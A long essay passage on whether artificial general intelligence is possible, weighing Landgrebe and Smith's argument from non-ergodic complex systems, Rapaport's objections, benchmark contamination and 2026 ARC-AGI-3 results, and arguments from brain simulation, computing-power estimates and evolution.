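Experiments can sometimes test a claim about learnability that nobody can prove. In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller noticed that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, could not sensibly complete the words "Three plus five equals". They argued that this was beyond any model that learned from text alone, because such a model has no contact with the things that numbers count. GPT-3, a larger model of the same type, could do simple sums. Guerzhoy suggests that either GPT-2 was too small to show what this type of training could achieve, or a model can learn something like a world model from text.

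A failed prediction about arithmetic does not show that everything else people do can be learned from text, but no sceptic is close to proving otherwise. A proof would need a precise description of human language and a demonstration that every feasible learning method fails on it, and nobody has supplied either.

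## The argument that complex systems such as minds cannot be modelled

The Ingenia theorem assumes that human behaviour follows a fixed distribution, from which an engineer can draw as many examples as she likes. The mathematician Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith deny that any such distribution exists. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), they argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because minds belong to a class of systems that mathematics cannot describe well enough for anyone to build them. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith 2026) restates the argument and responds to the claim that recent AI systems have refuted it.

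### The premises

The argument has five steps.

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic. Roughly, what one of them has done so far may not reveal what it will do later.
3. Mathematics can model such systems only in part, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms carry out mathematical models.
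5. So no computer can reproduce the behaviour that these systems generate, and AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish complex systems from logic systems, which may be complicated but follow a closed set of rules. A combustion engine is a logic system, so engineers can predict what it will do. *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence* (USI, 2023), a Swiss university's report on a seminar about the book, gives the motion of the planets as another logic system, and the global climate, the stock market and living organisms as complex ones. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) lists seven features that the book ascribes to complex systems: they gain and lose parts, their parts interact in different ways, several physical forces act in them at once, they take in energy from outside, they depend on their context, they are chaotic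 (tiny differences at the start grow into large ones), and they are non-ergodic.

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and they accept that a computer could run an exact model of a complex system if somebody had one. Their objection to the argument that computers can simulate any physical system is that nobody could ever obtain the model, not that computers are too slow. They call AGI mathematically impossible, but this objection, which they describe as the model's "in-practice unobtainability", is about what is feasible in practice.

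### Ergodicity

The definition of ergodicity applies to a system with a set of possible states, a rule T that moves it from one state to the next, and probabilities for the states that T leaves unchanged. The system is ergodic if no division of its states into two groups, each with a probability above zero, keeps it for ever in the group where it started. In 1931 George Birkhoff proved that in an ergodic system

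[f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] / n → E[f] as n grows

for almost every starting state x. Here f is any quantity with a finite average, and E[f] is its average over all the states, weighted by their probabilities. Tossing a fair coin is ergodic. One person who tosses it for long enough gets heads about half the time, which is also the share of heads when a large crowd tosses once each.

A process is non-ergodic if the average over one history never settles down, or settles on a value other than E[f]. Landgrebe and Smith take their example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, which suggests that wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player loses about as often as she wins, and a win and a loss together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Her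 wealth therefore changes by a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, a loss of about 5 per cent.

The gap grows over time. After 100 rounds, a player who starts with £100 has an expected wealth of about £13,150, but the median player has about 52p left, and only about one player in seven finishes ahead. A few extremely lucky players account for the high average.

Anyone who relies on the wrong average in this gamble will go broke, but the gamble is not hard to model. Its one-sentence rule is enough to work out the probability of every result. The planets are also non-ergodic, if we ignore their small pulls on one another. Each stays on its own orbit forever, so its average distance from the sun depends on where it began. Astronomers can still predict its position centuries ahead. Coin tosses, by contrast, are ergodic, but nobody can predict the next one.

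Landgrebe and Smith warn that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack regularity, meaning recurrent patterns. That makes their argument depend on irregularity, and none of the theorems they cite is about irregularity. Human behaviour also has many recurrent patterns, such as grammar, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models reproduce mostly correct syntax.

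### Learning when conditions change

The argument reaches machine learning through the difference between past and future data. A learning method looks for a program f that does well on n examples, each with an input xᵢ and a correct output yᵢ. Its average error on them is

R̂ₙ(f) = [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)] / n

where ℓ measures how bad a wrong output is. The engineer really wants to know R(f), the expected error on cases the program has not seen. If the examples and the new cases come from the same distribution, and there are enough examples, the first figure is a good estimate of the second. If the new cases come from a different distribution, that guarantee disappears. A program that learned to price houses from sales in 2006 might have had a tiny average error on them and still have been badly wrong in 2009.

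Landgrebe and Smith hold that with human intelligence the new cases always come from a different distribution, because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic. This confuses being non-ergodic with having a distribution that changes. Birkhoff's theorem is about systems whose probabilities never change, and a non-ergodic system can be one of these. Suppose half the machines in a factory always print 0 and the other half always print 1. A learner that watches only one machine will be wrong about half of the others, but it needs to watch more machines, since nothing in the factory changes. Language models do learn from the writing of many people, though a defender of the argument could fairly reply that all those people share one history and nobody can sample another.

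A model can also predict correctly when its success is no longer guaranteed. A student who hangs weights of one to five kilograms on a spring, and finds that it stretches two centimetres per kilogram, can predict the stretch for six kilograms. None of her examples was that heavy, so the distribution has changed completely, but the prediction is right as long as the spring still obeys the same law. Some human behaviour may be like the spring and some like the house prices, and we cannot determine which from the equations.

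| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| What "ergodic" means | Definition |
| In an ergodic system, the average over one long history equals the average over all states | Theorem |
| Low error on past examples guarantees nothing if the distribution changes | Correct |
| People and their surroundings are non-ergodic | Claim about the world, plausible for many quantities |
| No sample of human behaviour can ever be good enough to learn from | Linking premise, unproved |
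| Nobody will ever find mathematics that models such systems adequately | Linking premise, unproved |
| A machine needs such a model to do what people do | Linking premise, unproved |

### Rapaport's two senses of "cannot"

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, challenges the last two of these premises in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He points out that "complex systems cannot be modelled" could mean that nobody currently knows a method, or that no method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith claim the second in their book. They say the impossibility holds for a priori mathematical reasons, and they give the halting problem as an example. But the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable works by contradiction, and they derive no contradiction from supposing that somebody has modelled a complex system. They mostly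 review current methods and explain why each falls short, and they often write of "existing" or "known" mathematics.

In their book, Landgrebe and Smith grant that mathematicians will invent new types of model. But they say that modelling complex systems would take a bigger advance than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and they cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as leading scientists who have ruled this out. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. The opinion of two great physicists is some evidence about what mathematics will achieve, but it isn't a proof. In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith write only that they do not think the human mind can create the mathematics required.

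The book also compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport rejects the comparison because well-established physical laws rule out perpetual motion. Building AGI may be extremely difficult, but Landgrebe and Smith do not name a law it would break.

Rapaport's other main objection is that AGI does not require a perfect copy of the brain. In discussing self-driving cars, the book demands the reliability of a mathematical proof, which no human driver has. A machine only has to perform within the range of human ability, and it may do so by different means. Rapaport compares the book's argument to a claim that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. He does think that language models do not really understand anything, and that the book may be right that statistical learning alone will not produce AGI.

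Landgrebe and Smith deny that they asked for perfection. They reply that nobody can model such a system at any level of exactness, and that this applies even to a parrot that masters a new situation without trial and error. The book argues that approximations must fail because their errors grow exponentially. Errors do grow this way in long-range predictions of chaotic systems, but a machine that acts in the world can keep observing it. Weather forecasters start again from new measurements every few hours, and a driver does not work out where every car will be in ten minutes, because she can look again in one second.

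Simon grants that nobody may ever be able to predict in detail what a particular brain will do, just as nobody can say far in advance which houses a hurricane will hit. But a computer can simulate a typical hurricane. AGI likewise requires a mind of a certain general type, not a copy of a particular person's mind.

### Coping without a model

Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. On their own account, then, at least one physical system copes with a complex environment of which nobody has an adequate mathematical model. People's futures also differ from their pasts, so if a change of distribution were enough to make success impossible, people would fail too.

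Simon argues that "coping" can mean two things. It can mean doing as well as someone with accurate models of the weather, the markets and other people, but people do not cope in that sense. For example, nobody knows whether it will rain in a particular street at three o'clock a month from now, so a traveller packs both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Coping can also mean just getting by with rules of thumb, which a computer can follow too.

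Very simple devices also cope with things they do not model. James Watt's governor kept a steam engine at a steady speed with two spinning weights that closed a valve as the engine sped up. It worked whether the engine was driving one loom or twenty, although it had no model of the looms. A governor handles only one kind of disturbance, so the example does not show that anyone can build a device that handles as many as a person does.

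Landgrebe and Smith answer that a brain is a complex system and a computer is a logic system. A computer does only what its program specifies, and every program is a mathematical model. But this argument uses "model" in two senses. In one sense, a model is a set of equations that predicts what a system will do. Landgrebe and Smith may be right that nobody will ever have such equations for a mind or a city, but the governor worked without any for the looms. In the other sense, a model is any program, including a trained neural network. A machine certainly needs a model in that sense, but then the claim that no adequate model can be found just means that no program can do what people do, which is the conclusion of the argument.

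They also argue that nobody could ever supply the training data for much of human skill, because it is practical and unconscious. That is a good reason to doubt that text alone is enough. But a machine with sensors and limbs could collect data by acting, and Rapaport mentions Turing's suggestion of bringing up a machine as people bring up a child. Experiments would be needed to find out whether this works.

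### Contaminated benchmarks

AI systems score higher every few months on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare them, and many people take this as experimental evidence against Landgrebe and Smith. The 2026 paper argues that many of these scores are unreliable. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data, because the model may then be remembering answers rather than reasoning.

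Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from public software projects. The best systems scored nearly 80 per cent on it. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on the test. It had found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions. It had also audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. On SWE-bench Pro, a later test designed to limit contamination, leading models scored only about 23 per cent at its release. Landgrebe and Smith point out that its tasks are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap.

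However, some of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes a model look less capable than it is.

The rest of their case covers a wide range of tests. In multiple-choice exams, some commercial models could guess a wrong option that the researchers had hidden, which is hard to explain unless the models had already seen the questions. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects such contamination in all conditions. When one model marks another's answers, it tends to favour long ones. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith attribute all this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

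They say it would be a mistake to think that this proves their thesis, since a flawed test does not show whether an ability is present. They do predict that machines will fail tests that researchers keep secret, renew continually and protect from being gamed, because machines cannot cope with sequences that were missing from their training material. They cite "The Illusion of Thinking" as support, but its puzzle results have other explanations.

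### Games that nobody has seen before

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of roughly this kind on behalf of the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation. The test is a set of small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve every game. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions it needs.

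When the ARC-AGI-3 games came out in March 2026, Henry and colleagues reported that leading models scored below 1 per cent. Later that spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave newer models similarly low scores, 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. At the time, people could have cited these results as evidence that machines cannot handle new situations.

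ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent in September on games that the foundation does not publish. Astra was tested with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness lets every model carry forward only the notes it writes. With a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9 per cent. The lower score is the fair one for comparing models from different companies, but the second harness may be closer to the conditions of the human players, who could remember what they had been thinking.

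The difference between the harnesses also casts doubt on the earlier failures. In July OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, scored three times as high once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. In one game no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six with OpenAI's. So the apparent inability to learn was partly due to a loss of memory.

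ARC Prize had tested the games on about 500 members of the public. With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of the levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra's notes suggest how it played so efficiently. It recorded where the objects were, what rules they seemed to follow and which moves it planned, in a compact notation it invented as it played. When it could also write code, it wrote a route-finder for one maze game, added programs for fighting guards and tracking patrols, and compared its predictions with what happened. It started without a model of the maze and built one by exploring.

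Tycho, an independent system, works similarly. It writes a small program that imitates the game and tries to prove the program wrong before relying on it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed Tycho at 100 per cent on the public games in July 2026. This is much weaker evidence because Tycho's makers could study those games.

Landgrebe and Smith published their paper five weeks after the Astra results and do not discuss them. The results count against their prediction about unseen material, though not decisively. OpenAI may have trained Astra on the public games or on others like them, so the type of puzzle could have been familiar even if the games were new. Landgrebe and Smith could also reply that each game is a logic system, with fixed rules and a fixed goal. ARC Prize itself says that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

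The same reply applies to mathematics, where proofs also follow fixed rules. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks. If the proof is correct and new, the solution cannot have been in the model's training data. The results greatly weaken the claim that machines only repeat what was in their training data, but they have much less bearing on the claim that machines cannot cope with an open environment.

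### Whether AGI already exists

Some people believe that AGI already exists, which would settle the question. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying at Astra's launch that people may look back and decide that AGI was created around this time, and that "it might be about this model". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, went further and wrote that "AGI has arrived", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, an opinion piece by an AI engineer. Both men's companies stand to gain if customers and investors believe them.

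Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested, but the foundation does not claim that it is AGI. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, prefers the phrase "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman at some things and unreliable at others. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, suspect "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning a test with slightly different settings until the score peaks. Live Science also reports that Astra did no better than its predecessor on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's general index, and that it fell in the firm's rankings for workplace tasks from 44 occupations.

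Part of the disagreement is about words. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, while Brockman's remark leaves the term undefined. An older dispute, about the Turing test, is similar. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds that some people think language models have passed the test and are therefore intelligent, some think they have passed it but are not intelligent, and others think they have not passed it.

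If AGI means matching people across the range of cognitive tasks, the evidence that Astra is AGI is incomplete. The games and the mathematics cover a small part of that range, and the results on workplace tasks are mixed. But nobody has compared Astra with people across the whole range and shown that it falls short.

### What would refute the claim

Landgrebe and Smith claim that no machine will ever have AGI. Repeated failures to build such a machine could not prove this, because a single later success would refute it. Their book calls mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI. By that standard, a machine would refute the claim if it could converse as well as people do, with strangers, over months, on subjects not announced in advance.

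A demonstration in a messier setting would convince more people. A machine could run a shop for a year, dealing with suppliers, staff, complaints and unexpected problems, and its results could be compared with those of human managers who had the same information and budget. The organisers would have to fix the scoring in advance, base the pass mark on the human managers' results and make sure nobody was secretly helping the machine. They would also need to test it in several different jobs, because success at one might reflect a narrow skill. Someone could still say that a machine which passed had no real understanding, but that would be a claim about what intelligence is rather than about what machines can do.

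Landgrebe and Smith may not accept any test. They are confident that nobody can design one that detects reliability in changing conditions without developers optimising their systems for it. If they are right, no good score could be evidence against their view, which is hard to reconcile with their prediction that well-designed tests will show machines failing. Testing a machine on a year of real work avoids most of this difficulty, because no company can train its model on events that have not happened yet.

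## The human brain as evidence that general intelligence can be built

General intelligence already exists in one kind of physical system, the human brain. Most people who think AGI is possible argue from that fact, roughly as follows.

1. The brain is a physical system, and it does the cognitive tasks that people do.
2. A computer can simulate any physical system.
3. So a computer could simulate a brain and give the answers that the brain would give.
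4. So AGI is possible.

The evidence for the first premise is good. Strokes, anaesthetics and alcohol alter people's thinking by altering their brains. Even Landgrebe and Smith, who deny that anyone can build AGI, accept this premise. A brain needs a body and years of upbringing to learn what people know, so a simulation would have to include these or start from an adult brain. This requirement makes the simulation more work to build but does not affect the logic of the argument.

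The philosopher John Searle objected that a simulated brain need not understand anything, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. Rapaport replies that an imitation can be the real thing, particularly when the original works by handling information. A simulated pocket calculator, for example, really adds. This reply is enough if AGI means doing the tasks that people do, because a good translation is just as useful if it comes from a simulated brain. Whether the simulation would understand or feel anything is a separate question.

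Most of the difficulty is in the second premise, that a computer can simulate any physical system.

### The Church–Turing thesis and Deutsch's principle

The Church–Turing thesis does not establish this premise, although people often cite it in support. The thesis covers only procedures that a person could carry out by following rules, such as long division, and not natural processes in general, such as the activity of nerve cells. Turing also proved that one universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine if it has a description of it. If the thesis is true, it follows that a universal machine can carry out any algorithm. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle describes how this combination of thesis and theorem excited a generation of AI researchers. But the result applies to the brain only if the brain works by carrying out an algorithm, and neither the thesis nor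 the theorem gives any reason to think it does.

The physicist David Deutsch proposed a principle that does apply to brains. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, suggested that a universal computer working "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable" physical system. These terms have fairly exact meanings:

- The finitely realizable systems include every object on which someone could do an experiment.
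- A computer works by finite means if only a finite part of it changes at each step, the change depends only on a finite part, and someone could write down the rule for the change in full.
- A simulation is perfect if nobody could tell the computer from the system by preparing both in the same way and measuring the results. If the results are random, their probabilities must be identical.

A Turing machine cannot meet this standard in classical physics. A billiard ball's position can take any value in a continuous range, but the machine's input is a finite string of symbols, so almost no position has an exact description. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer. He argued that, as far as anyone knew in 1985, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. A quantum computer can do some tasks faster than an ordinary one, but both can compute the same functions of whole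 numbers.

Deutsch did not claim to have proved his principle. He gave it the same status as the conservation of energy, a general claim about nature that no single experiment can refute but that scientists would drop if a well-tested theory contradicted it. He also pointed out that logic does not prevent a physical device from computing something that no program can. A theory might imply, for example, that a certain device can tell which programs halt. Researchers could test this by running programs on an ordinary computer. If a program halted after the device had indicated it never would, the theory would be wrong.

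The basic postulates of quantum theory do not exclude such a device either. They require, roughly, that every process in an isolated system be reversible. A process that flips a bit if program number n halts, and otherwise leaves the bit alone, is reversible, because doing it twice restores the original state. But nobody has found a force in nature that would produce this process, and no experiment has confirmed Penrose's proposal that the brain uses non-computable physics.

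| Claim | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The Church–Turing thesis | Procedures that people can carry out by following rules | Widely accepted, but not open to proof |
| One universal Turing machine can imitate all the others | Turing machines | Theorem |
| Deutsch's principle | Every finite physical system | Conjecture, consistent with known physics |
| The brain is a physical system | Brains | Well supported by evidence |

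AGI does not need a perfect simulation of the brain. The lookup-table argument already shows, without Deutsch's principle, that some program matches everything a person does in a lifetime, but the table is far too large to build. To be useful, an argument from physics has to show that a much smaller program would work. An exact simulation on an ordinary computer would not be small, because describing the state of just 300 quantum particles, each with two basic states, can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰. A quantum computer avoids this exponential growth, but it would still need to represent every particle in the brain. A practical program would have to use a much coarser simulation, and Deutsch's principle does not establish that such a simulation would be good enough.

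### Whatever the laws of physics allow

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argued more broadly that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, given the right knowledge. If the laws permitted something that no technology could ever achieve, whatever people knew, that failure would be a regularity in nature. Deutsch holds that every regularity has an explanation, so a law of nature would have to explain this one, and the laws would then forbid the thing after all. By this argument, people could build general intelligence if they knew how, since brains show that the laws permit it.

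One objection is that people might never achieve something because it costs too much or because nobody has the right idea, and neither reason is a law of nature. Deutsch can answer that he is talking about what people could achieve, not what they will. This defends the claim but makes it much less useful, because finding the right knowledge may be the whole difficulty.

An encrypted message shows the problem. If the key has 256 bits, no law of physics prevents anyone from typing it in and reading the message. But there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, and if the cipher is good, no method is much better than trying them one by one. The message can be read with the right knowledge, but that knowledge may never be found. The program for AGI might be as hard to find as the key or much easier, and Deutsch's claim is true either way.

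In a 2012 essay, Deutsch argued that the universality of computation guarantees that AGI is possible. He did not infer from this that AGI was close, and argued that the field had made no progress in six decades and needed a breakthrough in philosophy. Many researchers would now dispute his assessment of the field, but it is compatible with AGI being possible.

### The equations and starting state of a brain

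Landgrebe and Smith discuss a version of the simulation argument that uses the equation for a closed quantum system,

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

Here H, the Hamiltonian, describes the energies of the particles and the forces between them, ħ is a constant of nature, and U(t) turns the starting state into the state at time t. Anyone who had H and the starting state of a brain could, in principle, calculate what it would do next. Landgrebe and Smith think this argument does not count against their view that minds are too complex to model.

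They object, correctly, that Deutsch's principle is only a conjecture. They also say that modern physics does not support it, because physicists' models of nature are very incomplete and mostly fit artificial or idealised settings. This second objection is less convincing for brains. Nobody can solve the equations for a whole cell, but the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons are among the best-tested parts of physics. An unknown force might still matter in the brain, but there is no evidence for one.

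Their main objection is that nobody could obtain the information needed, which includes the Hamiltonian and starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles and a description of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They could have made a stronger claim about the starting state. According to quantum theory, nobody can completely determine the unknown state of a single system, because measuring it disturbs it. It is therefore physically impossible to make an exact copy of a particular living brain by measuring it, however good the instruments are.

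But thought can hardly depend on the brain's exact state. Molecules in a warm brain collide many billions of times a second, and people can hold the same thought throughout. The features that matter to thought must be coarse enough to persist through these collisions. Rapaport borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, in which a hot-air balloonist uses temperature and pressure instead of applying the laws of mechanics to every atom in the balloon. The atomic description contains far more information, but most of it would only distract her. Neuroscientists do not yet know what the equivalents of temperature and pressure are for thought, though candidates include the timing of nerve signals, the strengths of connections and some of the chemistry.

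Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one possible history, and would not predict what happens in an open environment. The brain has the same limits, and AGI only has to do about as well as a person.

### Whether AGI needs a simulation

Copying a brain is only one way to build a machine that does what brains do. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, in which a machine follows the same steps as the original, from simulation, in which it only has to produce the same results. Two calculators that multiply by different methods simulate each other, but neither emulates the other. The physicists' simulation of a brain would be an emulation in Rapaport's terms. AGI does not require emulation, because a machine only has to perform within the human range. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in 1977 that we could fly although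 we still did not understand feathers.

So if Landgrebe and Smith are right about the equations and the starting state, they have ruled out only one method, copying the brain. But Deutsch's principle is about copying physical systems, so it provides no assurance that a simpler design would work. The case for a simpler design needs other evidence, such as experience with existing machines.

Some people try to fill this gap with a theorem about neural networks. In 1989 George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved that a network with one hidden layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network approximates it. Landgrebe and Smith correctly point out that suitable weights may exist without training ever finding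 them. The theorem also sets no limit on the number of units, so the network might be as impractical as the lookup table.

They also object that intelligent behaviour may not be a stable function, because complex systems keep changing. This objection is weaker, because a function can take a person's whole history as its input. The lookup table does this by giving each history its own row and reply.

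### Chalmers's argument and Carlsmith's estimate

The arguments so far concern what is possible in principle. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used the brain to argue about what will happen.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate it before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

By "AI" Chalmers means a machine at least as intelligent as people, and by "before long" he means within centuries. A defeater is anything that prevents people from using their ability to build such a machine, such as a natural disaster or a lack of motivation (Prinz 2013). Prinz is discussing Chalmers's further conclusion, that machines will become far more intelligent than people, and he stresses that its likelihood depends on the likelihood of defeaters. The likelihood of AGI depends on them too. If someone thinks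 the premises have an 80 per cent chance of being true, and that there is a 50 per cent chance of no defeater if they are, the argument supports only a 40 per cent chance that AGI will arrive this way.

The clause about defeaters does not cover ignorance. If nobody ever works out how to emulate a brain, the second premise is false. That premise is a forecast, so it needs evidence about scanning and modelling as well as about the laws of physics. A wiring diagram may not be enough to simulate a nervous system. Researchers published one for the 302 nerve cells of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986 (a human brain has about 86 billion), but for decades afterwards nobody could turn it into a simulation that reproduced all the worm's behaviour. The diagram shows which cells connect but not how strongly each affects the others.

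Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He measured computing power in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs each second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do tasks as well as the brain does, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is necessary.

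One of Carlsmith's four methods counts the signals in the brain. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which one nerve cell affects another. If each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 signals a second, the brain handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The top of this range is 10,000 times the bottom, mainly because nobody knows how much of what happens at a synapse matters for thought.

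Another method starts with a part of the brain whose job computers can already do fairly well, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. A third uses the communication between parts of the brain.

Carlsmith's "limit method" starts from the brain's energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing a bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each operation in an equivalent program corresponds to at least one erased bit in the brain, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s must be enough to run the program. That assumption is plausible but unproved.

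All these figures are for running the right program, which Carlsmith warns may be very hard to create. A single modern AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. If his central estimate is right, processing speed is no longer the main obstacle, though memory and communication between chips might be.

The estimate also excludes the computing needed to find the program. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 20 years would do about 6 × 10²³ operations. Developers have used more than ten times as many to train a single language model, and people still disagree about whether any such model matches a person. Either the brain needs more computing power than Carlsmith's central estimate, or it learns much more efficiently than these models, perhaps because evolution had already found part of the program.

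### A blind process produced intelligence

A second argument from nature is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight and without aiming at it. Engineers can choose a goal, borrow ideas from one design for another and skip intermediate forms that would have had to survive in the wild. They should therefore be able to produce intelligence too, and probably much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued along these lines in the 1970s, and Chalmers also gives a version.

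Evolution also had the advantage of scale. Perhaps 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, and with 100,000 nerve cells each, they have 10²⁴ in total. Simulating that many cells for a billion years, at 1,000 operations per cell per second, would take about 3 × 10⁴³ operations. A million chips running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would need about 10¹⁵ years. Engineers could skip some of this work, since most of those insects contributed nothing to human intelligence, but nobody knows how much.

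In 2012 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a less obvious problem. However rarely intelligence evolves, anyone who can ask about it lives on a planet where it did. We therefore can't infer how likely intelligence is to evolve from the fact that it evolved on our own planet, much as someone who interviews only lottery winners can't infer the odds of winning from the fact that they all won.

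Suppose there are 10²² suitable planets. If intelligence evolves on one in a thousand of them, it appears about 10¹⁹ times. If it evolves on one in 10¹⁸, it appears about 10,000 times. In both cases there are observers, and all of them find that intelligence evolved on their planet. Philosophers disagree about whether our existence favours either possibility. Some think it doesn't, because observers would find this in both cases. Others think we should give more weight to possibilities that contain more observers, in which case our existence favours the first by a factor of 10¹⁵.

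Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that this selection effect does not distort, such as the intelligence of other animals. Crows and octopuses solve problems well, and their lineages split from ours more than 300 million and more than 500 million years ago, respectively. People could have existed even if crows had been stupid, so the cleverness of crows is evidence that some steps towards intelligence are not extremely hard. This evidence doesn't cover steps that only our own ancestors took, such as those towards language, or steps that all three lineages inherited.

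When evolutionary steps are very improbable, their spacing is almost no evidence of how hard each one was. Suppose evolution required four steps, each of which would normally take far longer than the 5 billion years available. On the rare planets where all four happen in time, they come about a billion years apart on average, whether a step would normally take 100 billion years or 100 trillion. The spacing can still suggest how many steps there were. The roughly 600 million years between the first nerve cells and people are probably too short for a long series of such steps. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that evidence of this kind resolves the selection problem wholly or in part, depending on which view about observers is right.

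Guerzhoy argues that people who think it intractable to produce creatures with human language must accept that either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. The same selection effect weakens this dilemma. He mentions that it might explain the unlikely event, but he finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP, as a minority of complexity theorists do. Whether that is the better choice depends on how unlikely the event was. If the chance were 1 in 2⁷⁰ on each planet, the event would happen on about eight of 10²² planets, and all the observers would live on those eight. If the chance were 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the event would almost certainly happen nowhere in the observable universe, though the whole universe may be much larger.

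Selection effects bear only on how hard intelligence was to produce. The human brain is still an intelligent physical system, which is strong evidence that AGI is possible in principle.

### What else the argument would show

Rapaport quotes two AGI researchers, Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who wrote in 2007 that AGI seems quite possible "by all known science" and is "merely an engineering problem", though a very difficult one. It is fair to conclude from the existence of brains that AGI seems possible, but an engineering problem could take a year to solve or never be solved.

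An argument against AGI is suspect if it would also rule out something that exists, and an argument for AGI is suspect if it would also show that people can soon build something they have long failed to build. The Sun is a physical system that produces energy by fusing hydrogen, and in 1920 the astronomer Arthur Eddington suggested that people might one day control this source of power. Engineers have been trying to build a fusion power station since they set off the first hydrogen bomb in 1952, but none yet supplies electricity to the public. The Sun was good evidence that fusion was possible, but it did not provide a method people could copy, because it relies on the gravity of 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms of matter. It also gave no indication of how much a fusion power station would cost or when one would be built.

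Existence proofs from nature often leave these questions open. The ribosome, which assembles proteins in cells, left them open in the dispute over molecular machines. The brain is more encouraging than the Sun in one respect, because it weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses less power than many light bulbs. General intelligence therefore does not inherently require enormous amounts of matter or energy. But a brain grows from a single cell and then learns for years, and engineers cannot yet reproduce that growth or fully explain that learning.

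## The case against flying machines in 1901–1903 and the record of expert forecasts

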